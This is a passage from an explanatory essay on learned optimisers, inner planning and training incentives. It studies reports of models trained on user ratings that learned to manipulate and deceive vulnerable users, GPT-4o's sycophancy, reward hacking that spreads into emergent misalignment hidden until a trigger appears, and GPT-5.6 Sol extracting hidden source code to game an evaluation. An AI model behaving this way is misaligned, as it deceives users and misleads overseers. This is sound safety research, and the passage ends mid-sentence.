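Order sensitivity rules out exact gradient descent on the whole batch, but it doesn't rule out every similar algorithm. In a language model, the computation at each token can't use later tokens. Suppose the two-layer calculation above works under this restriction, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 5), which no single *w* fits exactly. The prediction for *x* = 3 is then 5.70 in this order and 5.64 in the reverse order. This difference is probably too small to explain the sensitivity of real models, but we should expect some order dependence.

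Shen and colleagues' most informative test compared giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in a prompt with using gradient descent to train it on the same examples. They trained either the whole model or parts of single layers. On four text classification tasks, the two methods produced clearly different accuracies and favoured different next words. When the task was to sort news articles by topic, training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and raising this to 69% took 512 examples. With few examples, prompting generally worked better than training, perhaps because a prompt helps the model identify a task it can already do.

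The comparison can't rule out gradient descent on some small model hidden in the activations, because there are too many possible hidden models to test, so Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis. So far, there is good evidence that training can produce this form of inner learning, but no clear evidence that it explains how ordinary language models learn from prompts.

### Optimisers that designers build in

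Von Oswald and colleagues developed the *mesa-layer*, which computes the best fit directly instead of approximating it over several layers. It finds the linear model that minimises the squared error on the sequence so far plus a penalty on large weights. If the penalty were negligible, a single mesa-layer would give *w* = 2 and predict 6 on the examples in the table. In the team's experiments on artificial sequences, a network with one standard attention layer and one mesa-layer did better than transformers with seven attention layers.

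The advantage is less obvious in language models, for which *MesaNet* (2025) develops this approach. On one group of eight benchmarks, MesaNet scored 49.7 on average and a transformer about 48.4. But a model whose attention reached only four tokens scored 47.8, so these benchmarks hardly test the use of a long prompt. On another group of four, the model with the four-token limit scored only 25.5, while MesaNet scored 40.6 and the transformer 42.2. The built-in optimiser therefore didn't beat standard attention on the tests where context mattered most.

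Building the optimiser into the network also gives designers only partial control over its objective. They choose squared error, but training determines how the layer turns tokens into the inputs and targets it fits.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, extend the idea to whole systems by describing a machine learning model as a set of optimisation problems, some nested inside others and each with its own flow of information. In this description, the optimiser that trains the model belongs to the same family as the model's layers. They treat Adam and gradient descent with momentum as memories that use gradient descent to compress past gradients.

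Momentum, a simple case, keeps a running average *m* of the gradients, for example by replacing *m* with 0.9*m* + 0.1*g* after each new gradient *g*. If *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, the new average is 2.8. A gradient descent step on ½(*m* − *g*)² with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 2 − 0.1 × (2 − 10), which is also 2.8.

The correspondence also works in the other direction. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a linear layer trained by gradient descent computes the same thing as linear attention over its training examples. In the table, the weight after one step, *w* = 1.0, is the sum of 0.2 from the first example and 0.8 from the second, so a program could store either the weight or the examples and give the same answers. They derived new optimisers for ordinary networks by replacing linear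 attention in this equivalence with the rules from MesaNet and a related architecture. These optimisers performed competitively with Muon, a recent alternative to Adam.

These descriptions are useful for designing models, but they define "optimiser" very broadly. If a running average counts as an optimiser because each update is a gradient step on a small quadratic, then finding an inner optimiser in that sense is no reason for concern.

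### Whether in-context gradient descent is a mesa-optimiser

Both groups led by von Oswald call their trained networks mesa-optimisers. Readers on AI safety forums disagreed about whether the name fits. Some argued that it follows the 2019 paper, because the networks, like the training process, reduce an objective by a recognised optimisation algorithm.

Opponents replied that the objective isn't explicitly represented anywhere. On this view, the linear attention layer is like the short program from earlier, 0.6*w* + 1.2. It carries out "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed operation, with no part that could be changed to make it minimise a different loss.

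In the example, with the loss |2 − *w*| + |4 − 2*w*|, the gradient depends on the errors only through their signs, and at *w* = 0 it is −(1 + 2) = −3. One step with η = 0.1 gives *w* = 0.3 and a prediction of 0.9. The attention layer multiplies and adds but can't replace an error with its sign, so no learning rate would make it follow this loss.

But the same layer is easy to retarget to new data. If the prompt contains (1, 5) and (2, 10) instead, the layer moves towards *w* = 5. This makes it more flexible than the short program, whose data was fixed in the code, but it still cannot be retargeted to a new measure of error. Defenders of the name asked whether a circuit that switched between three losses on request would qualify.

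A third group of readers considered the label unimportant because the danger comes from objectives about consequences in the world, and fitting a line to examples is harmless. They seem right about the risk, but it doesn't follow that only systems that plan for consequences are optimisers. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset doesn't plan for consequences either, so that rule would exclude the original base optimiser. In-context gradient descent is good evidence that networks can contain an optimisation algorithm, but we need different experiments to find out whether they plan.

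### Why researchers intervene as well as probe

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. If a probe can predict where a chess network will move two turns later, the activations contain that information, but the network might not use it.

Suppose a tiny network receives *x*, computes *a* = *x* and *b* = 2*x*, and outputs 3*a*. A probe can recover *x* perfectly from either *a* or *b*, so probing can't show which one the output depends on. Intervening can, because setting *b* to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting *a* to zero makes it zero.

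Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to planning. Careful researchers therefore compare the intended change with random or misplaced ones. They also check that a probe is reading information from the network rather than computing it itself, for instance by training the same probe on an untrained network.

### Looking ahead in chess

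In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. They removed the search and kept only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can look for information about a move on the squares involved.

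They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, and paired each one with a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered position into the original and measured how much the network's confidence in the right move fell.

Copying had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares of the first move and the alteration, copying at the most influential remaining square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

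One attention head appeared to carry information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Zeroing one attention value in that head, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

The result depends on the choice of puzzles. Many of them involve sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The network learned by imitating moves that an earlier version had found by searching. Its look-ahead therefore fits the earlier suggestion that training on the output of planners can produce planning, and is weaker evidence that training only to win games would do so.

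The argument that standard networks can't easily build loops implies that training would have to build many copies of similar routines. It seems to have done so in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They found 22 attention heads whose patterns resembled knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about the later move's consequences, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test. Evidently, the network could look ahead despite the need for copies and the fixed amount of computation that Vendrov emphasises in objecting to inner search.

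Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers multiple sequences of moves, with information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This behaviour varied greatly between positions.

Even where look-ahead occurs, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the original tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. An investigator who found only the look-ahead circuit could therefore predict the wrong move.

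### Plans in a box-pushing game

The strongest evidence of inner search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from reward on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning algorithm, but its architecture reuses the same parameters for three rounds of computation before each action.

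For each square, the probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. They were far more accurate when using the agent's activations than when using the board alone. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" signal to squares on the short route and a direction signal to the start of the long route. If the agent used these signals as a plan, it should fill in the rest of the long route by itself. As a control, they added random signals of similar size.

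| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random signals | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The raw success rates overstate the effect because the random signals succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely. The difference is still large, especially in the third layer.

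The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' predictions steadily became more accurate. The agent's ability to solve more levels after waiting developed during training alongside the plan signals. In individual levels, the agent extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. These replacements are important because they suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but the evidence for them comes from examples and not from a count.

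In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could do this in a similar Sokoban network. Some groups of activations, which they call path channels, store future moves. The parameters connecting them shift a move to the next square in the right direction, so a route grows step by step from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can grow in their place. This is a form of backtracking, which many ordinary search programs use to abandon dead ends.

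The agent's repeated computation makes search easier to learn, because the same parameters can extend a route many times. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent that does only one round of computation per action, and in a different type of network that lacks this recurrent design. These results support premise 4 in a setting where the designers supplied neither plans nor examples of planning to imitate.

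### Rhymes in language models

Rhyming verse can be used to test planning in language models, because ending a line with a particular word requires earlier words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes two stages. In *forward planning*, the model represents the coming rhyme by the end of the first line. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. A model that represents the rhyme early but uses it only to choose the last word does forward planning without backward planning.

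The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the researchers found activations for candidate rhyming words at the line break before a poem's second line. When they suppressed the planned word there and inserted another, the completion changed. The same intervention at other positions had no such effect. This is persuasive because, at the line break, the model had not yet written any of the line that the planned word would end.

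Tests for planning in open-weight models have given mixed results. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to test whether the line break carried more information about the rhyme than the first position after it. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models showed a clear difference. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was consistent with zero.

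*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a simpler mechanism. The model starts the second line with little planning. Partway through, activations that signal the approaching end of the line make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the sound it needs for the rhyme. Those activations persist until the model produces a rhyming word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* tried Anthropic's intervention on open models, using openly available *transcoders*, which translate activations into more interpretable features. The rhyme never changed to the intended one under any of six ways of counting. The intervention strongly influenced the next word and nothing after it. When the researchers applied it throughout the line, the inserted word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them.

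Open models may still plan despite this failure. Magnitudes in these experiments differed by a factor of about a million between transcoders, so the tools had a large influence on the results. But the failure does mean that the Claude result hasn't yet generalised, and that a probe's success at the line break isn't enough to establish backward planning.

### What the searches rank, and who can change it

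Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an inner search and an explicitly represented objective. The experiments satisfy it to different degrees:

| Network | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent an objective? | What can people change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No, it improves one implied model | Squared error is implicit in the arithmetic | The data, through the prompt |
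| Chess network | Probably, in some positions | It estimates winning chances, but their role in look-ahead is unclear | The strength of look-ahead, by intervention |
| Sokoban agents | Apparently, by replacing blocked routes | It tracks the targets, but nobody has isolated a score for plans | The targets, by changing the level, and the route, by intervention |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing verse | It has candidate words, but how it ranks them is unclear | It represents a word to aim for | The word, by intervention |

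The Sokoban agents come closest to the learned optimisers described in the 2019 paper, which makes premise 2 fairly secure for small networks in suitable games. They also complicate premise 9, the claim that inner search would be harmless because it solves limited problems and doesn't look for ways to change the world. A Sokoban agent chooses actions by their effects on its world, and it is harmless because that world is a grid with four boxes.

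There is much less evidence about learned objectives. The Sokoban interventions changed the agent's route but not its aim of getting boxes onto targets, and the Claude intervention replaced one rhyming word with another. A stronger test would try to change the goal of the search. If researchers could make a Sokoban agent plan routes away from the targets by editing a few activations or parameters, they would have good evidence that the network stores its objective separately from its search method.

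## Whether the training loop itself can act on the world

The Sokoban agents choose moves for their effects, but they can affect only a few boxes on a grid. According to the harmless-optimiser argument (premises 7 to 9), the procedure that trained them is even safer, because it ranks parameter settings rather than possible futures. By the same argument, a search inside a network may be just as harmless.

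We have already seen that the safety of one optimiser is little evidence for the safety of another. We also need to check the factual claim in premise 8, that training only changes parameters. Whether this is true depends on where the training data come from.

### Solving a problem and changing the world

*Two senses of "optimizer"*, a forum essay by one of the researchers behind the 2019 paper, separates systems that solve an optimisation problem from systems that optimise their surroundings, a distinction close to Demski's selection and control. Gradient descent is of the first kind, as is a linear program solver, which might work out the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional targets. If somebody wired the solver's output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to go anywhere in particular. By contrast, a simple reinforcement learning agent that keeps a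 table of how well each action has worked ends up steering its environment without running a search.

A system that only solves problems doesn't start trying to influence the world just because it gets better at solving them. The essay compares a computer that solves huge linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well be the better solver.

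Some readers objected that the boundary leaks, because every program runs on hardware that gives off heat and radio signals. Others replied that these side effects aren't optimisation, because a system optimises its surroundings only if it systematically brings about some particular state of them. If all its feedback comes from inside the computer, nothing favours one outside state over another. That seems right for gradient descent on stored data, but it doesn't answer another objection from the same discussion, that gradient descent may first build a network with a harmless search and later change it into one that searches over actions.

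The danger seems to depend on three features that the word "optimiser" runs together:

| System | Objective about the outside world? | Forecast of what its actions cause? | Means of acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on stored data | No | No | Only on the parameters |
| Solver given a model of the world and a goal | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody carries out its plan |
| Thermostat | Yes, in effect | No | Yes, the heating |
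| Agent with a table of past rewards | Yes, through the reward | No | Yes, in its environment |

The agent with the table does not need a forecast because it can try an action, record the reward and try again. A training procedure that repeatedly tests the models it produces in the real world could do the same.

*Thoughts on dangerous learned optimization* therefore argues that search inside a question-answering model should be safe if developers train the model offline, on data collected in advance. A bias towards simplicity might favour a search routine, since one routine can serve many tasks, but the author sees no reason for a goal to develop on top of it. One reader doubted that anyone could build a system that solves very hard problems without also getting a powerful optimiser in other domains. The author replied that such a model would answer an unfamiliar question well or badly, and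 that a sudden attempt to change the world would be a very strange kind of failure. The author expected more danger from a model rewarded for a whole conversation. Its early replies affect what the person writes next, so training would already be selecting it for influencing somebody.

### Dangerous answers from a system without goals

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the opposing case that strong optimisation is dangerous even if the result has no goals. It still accepts premise 8, describing training as a stage "where nobody can be hurt".

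The argument is a story about a language model that has no memory and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and then run all the code. The model doesn't want paperclips or want to become an agent. It wrote the script because scripts are a familiar tool and this one might work. But the script and the model together pursue an objective, and some of the programs they generate might improve the whole system.

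The story shows that the three features needn't come from the same source. The user supplies the objective, the model supplies a rough forecast of what would work, and the computer supplies the means. According to the author, forbidding scripts wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a model that only gave advice about running a paperclip factory might still help to invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could later misuse or lose control of.

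This is a good objection to premise 9 for open-ended questions, where a better answer can mean a more drastic one. It is much weaker for narrow questions, because the best possible answer to "sort this list" is a sorted list, however powerful the search. The story also works only if the model gives an answer far better than anything it was trained on, and the author concedes that nothing in training selected for that. In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it, but this safeguard is weaker now that developers routinely let models run the commands they write.

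### A forecast that affects its own accuracy

Premise 8 itself is doubtful when a model's outputs affect the data that it is later scored on. Suppose a company publishes a forecast θ, between 0 and 4, of how many dollars the price of some commodity will rise next month. Traders react to the forecast, so the actual rise has a mean of 1 + 0.5θ. Suppose too that a higher forecast makes traders behave more alike, so that the variance is 4 − θ. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and the forecast:

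(4 − θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)²

| Published forecast θ | Mean outcome | Variance | Squared gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The company could retrain repeatedly on fresh data, each time setting the forecast to the average of the latest outcomes. Starting from 0, the forecast goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, where retraining no longer changes it. The expected error there is 2.

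Alternatively, the company could publish different forecasts in different months and keep whichever turned out more accurate. A forecast of 2.5 has an expected error of about 1.56, so it beats 2. Repeating this leads to a forecast of 4, where the expected error is only 1 because the market has no randomness left and the price always rises by exactly 3. Nobody at the company has to understand why 4 works or intend to influence anyone.

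Both procedures use squared error, but they score a forecast on different outcomes. On outcomes recorded while the company was publishing 2, a forecast of 2.5 has an expected error of 2 + 0.25 = 2.25, which is worse than the expected error of 2 for a forecast of 2. On outcomes that follow the publication of 2.5, the forecast of 2.5 has an error of 1.56, which is better.

Ordinary gradient descent behaves like retraining. For a recorded outcome *y*, the slope of the squared error is 2(θ − *y*). When the outcomes come from publishing θ, this slope averages θ − 2, which is zero at θ = 2. The slope of the company's actual expected error is 0.5θ − 2, which is zero at θ = 4. The difference, −0.5θ, comes from the forecast's effect on the traders, which gradient descent leaves out. If the company started at 4 and took small gradient steps on fresh outcomes, its forecast would drift down to 2 and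 its expected error would double.

So even with live data, gradient descent doesn't account for some of its influence on the world. The update changes the forecast as if the forecast had no effect on what the traders did.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss once in use. In the price example, 2 is stable and 4 is optimal.

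One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody's forecast affected it. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast slightly reduces the expected squared error, from 0.1875 to about 0.1833, because it makes the coin less random.

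Perdomo and colleagues proved that full retraining and repeated gradient steps both converge to a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Otherwise training may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could fail in this way if every driver avoided whichever road it predicted would be busy.

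The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory of performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data shift, but leaves out what people are trying to achieve. The theory also needs a convex loss, which neural networks lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by letting the data depend on a network's predictions and not directly on its parameters. This makes sense because two networks that give identical predictions should have identical effects. The paper also looks for stable models by repeated retraining.

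Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models must be close together. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can also be far from optimal, and they developed algorithms that directly minimise a model's post-deployment loss. A forecaster who wants accuracy would consider this an improvement, but it looks more worrying for safety, because such an algorithm is rewarded for making people easier to predict, while ordinary retraining is not.

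### Which effects the update gives credit for

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) offers a similar explanation for networks that answer many questions. Suppose a network can answer one question in a way that adds 0.1 to its loss but makes the next question easier, reducing the loss there by 1. The total loss would fall by 0.9. But the update for the first question discourages that answer, because it raised the loss on that question. The update for the second question strengthens whatever produced a good answer to it, without specifically reinforcing whatever made the question easy.

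The same part of the network might happen to do both jobs and so get the credit by accident. Demski expects this to be fragile, because other parts could also learn to answer the easy question without incurring the 0.1 penalty, and they would gradually displace the part that manipulates. Demski presents this as rough intuition and asks whether anyone can make it precise. The missing −0.5θ in the price example makes it precise for one very simple case.

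Demski welcomes this insensitivity to side effects. When we train a predictor, we want it to become more accurate by changing its predictions, not by changing the world to match them.

Reinforcement learning removes the protection whenever it adds up rewards over time. If the two questions belong to one episode, the first answer gets credit for −0.1 + 1 = +0.9, and the update makes it more likely. This requires only that the model tried the answer, not that anything understood how it made the second question easier. Premise 8 is right that gradient descent has no model of the world and makes no plans, but that is less reassuring than it seems, because natural selection has no model of the world either and still favours traits for their effects.

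Demski points out that the argument about credit also doesn't rule out learned optimisers. If one inner optimiser handled both questions, it would receive the credit it had arranged from the second. In the comments, one reader suggested that a network trained to predict might come to have as its objective the number in the computer's memory that records its loss, and eventually tamper with it. Another thought this unlikely because such an objective requires a detailed model of the computer, and training usually finds simpler proxies first.

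Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* turns some of these questions into a story about a powerful prediction machine whose forecasts may change what they describe. John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), considers a machine that knows the world contains an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but doesn't identify that predictor with itself. Such a machine wouldn't necessarily treat its next output as a way to influence people. That would give some protection against deliberate manipulation, but none against the effects of a company trying several versions of the machine and keeping the one with the best record.

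### Experiments with an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of adding such a loop. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data that the learner itself causes. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the learner doesn't act on it.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting 0 for both minimises the expected error at any one step. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 gives an average total squared error of 2, whereas always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces it to about 1.25. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't learn to do this, because the only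 gradient it computes for the second prediction pulls it back towards 0.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because the method copies parameters, those of a learner that happens to predict above 0.5 at the right moment can spread through the population. Learners almost always behaved as intended without population-based training, but often exploited the shift when it was used with a large population, even though the loss was the same.

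The second test was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating gains ½ immediately but loses 1 in the next round. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE and set it to count only the immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. It did so reliably until they added population-based training, after which it often learned to cooperate. Cooperation is the undesirable result in this test because it means that the learner is acting on future consequences it was set to ignore.

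An outer loop that used REINFORCE instead of copying had the same effect, but only when it added up rewards over more than one round. So an outer loop that uses a gradient method, not just one that resembles evolution, can find such incentives, provided its score covers enough of the consequences.

One Q-learner failed without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In three runs out of five, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that repeats itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −½. Cooperation therefore looks about as good as defection, even though defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards evidently doesn't guarantee that it will.

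Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users whose interests matched the top article visited more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also shifted faster, typically until only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

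The attempted remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its manipulation. This almost eliminated the problem in the two small tests, except with some small populations, but it didn't work on the simulated news site.

All three environments are tiny, and the researchers built them so that influencing the data would be advantageous, so the results don't show how often it is advantageous in practice. But they show that a loss function and a learner that seem harmless in one training setup can produce manipulation in another. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on gradient descent being harmless in itself.

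### Training on approval from users

Chatbot developers can train models directly on ratings from their users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tests this with simulated users and reinforcement learning. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest.

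Training would favour telling vulnerable users apart from others. Suppose a manipulative reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.2. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.2, or about −0.19. Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.01. With manipulation this rare, a developer who checked a few dozen random conversations might not find any. The main weakness of this evidence is that real people may not react as the simulated users did.

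A milder case involved real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. By its count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

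Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The decision to release the update served as an outer loop. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions. Those tests persuaded OpenAI to release the update.

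Both loops therefore selected for what users liked, and neither required the model to have a goal or make forecasts. The incident is weaker evidence that training exploits its own effects on people, because most people already enjoy some flattery and a fixed collection of old ratings could have taught the model the same habit. To show the kind of shift that Krueger and colleagues simulated, researchers would need evidence that talking to the model had changed what users wanted, and that later training or testing had rewarded the model for that change.

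OpenAI blamed its reliance on short-term feedback, and the obvious remedy is to measure satisfaction over weeks or months. That would help catch harm that takes time to appear, but it would also reward a model for lasting changes in its users. If a chatbot made people more dependent on it, for example, they might keep coming back and rating it highly, and a longer test would count this as success.

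## What recent models show about what training selects

A chatbot that flatters people does what their ratings rewarded, but the ratings don't show whether it is seeking approval or flattering out of habit. The same doubt arises whenever we infer a trained system's objective from its behaviour. Researchers first tested such inferences in small games, where they could change the situation and watch what the agent did.

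### Coins, walls and cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the original CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on levels where the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, and the only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The agents still picked up the moved coin fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of these successes were probably accidents. The trained agent closed only about 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and even this small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

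"Run to the end" could mean "go right" or "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The training method also trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the training levels, where going right led to both the wall and the coin, the programmers rewarded the coin, the critic came to assign high value to the wall, and the agent learned to go right.

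In another test, the agents were trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Pursuing colour and pursuing shape had earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the implicit bias of the network and its training.

More varied training helps, but the amount of variety needed differs between games. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The failure was harder to fix in a maze with a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a small region near the corner, the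 agents kept using the location as a guide, and they stopped only once the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep an unintended objective despite some evidence against it in the training data.

None of this shows that the agents searched. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a "device" following a fixed policy. They tested this in a small grid, scoring each hypothesis by how improbable it made the path (lower is better). For an agent that went to where the goal used to be, the scores were 14.1 for pursuing a reward and 30 for a device. For one that got stuck, they were 72 for pursuing a reward and 69 for a device. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, but it can't distinguish a route planner from a lookup table because it uses only behaviour.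 Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their paper does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### When the same cheating teaches different things

Language models trained with reinforcement learning often develop a different problem, called reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program pass its tests without making it work. Researchers have found that a model that learns such tricks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. They call this *emergent misalignment*.

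*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models' scores on tests of misalignment clearly rose when they started to hack their rewards, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Models trained with *inoculation prompts*, which presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, ended up with misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

This bears on whether the base objective determines what a network learns. Both groups of hackers earned reward for the same behaviour, but their prompts contained different information about it. On the strict definition from earlier, the base objective includes the training data, so one could reply that changing the prompt changes the objective. But then knowing the grading rule tells us much less about what the network learns than people usually assume.

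A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose parameter *a* raises the log odds of cheating in every situation, while *b* raises them only when the prompt permits cheating. At first the model cheats 1% of the time, with or without permission. Training then raises the log odds by 4 on the prompts it uses. If those prompts never give permission, *b* has no effect on the reward, so *a* rises by 4. If they always give permission, the reward has the same slope in both parameters, so each rises by 2.

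| Training prompts | Later cheating without permission | Later cheating with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Never give permission | 36% | 36% |
| Always give permission | 7% | 36% |

The two models cheat equally often on their own training prompts and earn the same reward there. The second cheats much less when it isn't given permission, because gradient descent made its cheating depend partly on the prompt. But it still tends to cheat when a prompt resembles its training prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger appears in the context.

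The toy model leaves out the spread from cheating to other kinds of misbehaviour. It has a parameter for cheating but none for, say, lying to a user about something unrelated.

### How good a model is depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, came across reward hacking when it tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR's usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model they had run in the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended enormously on what they did about this:

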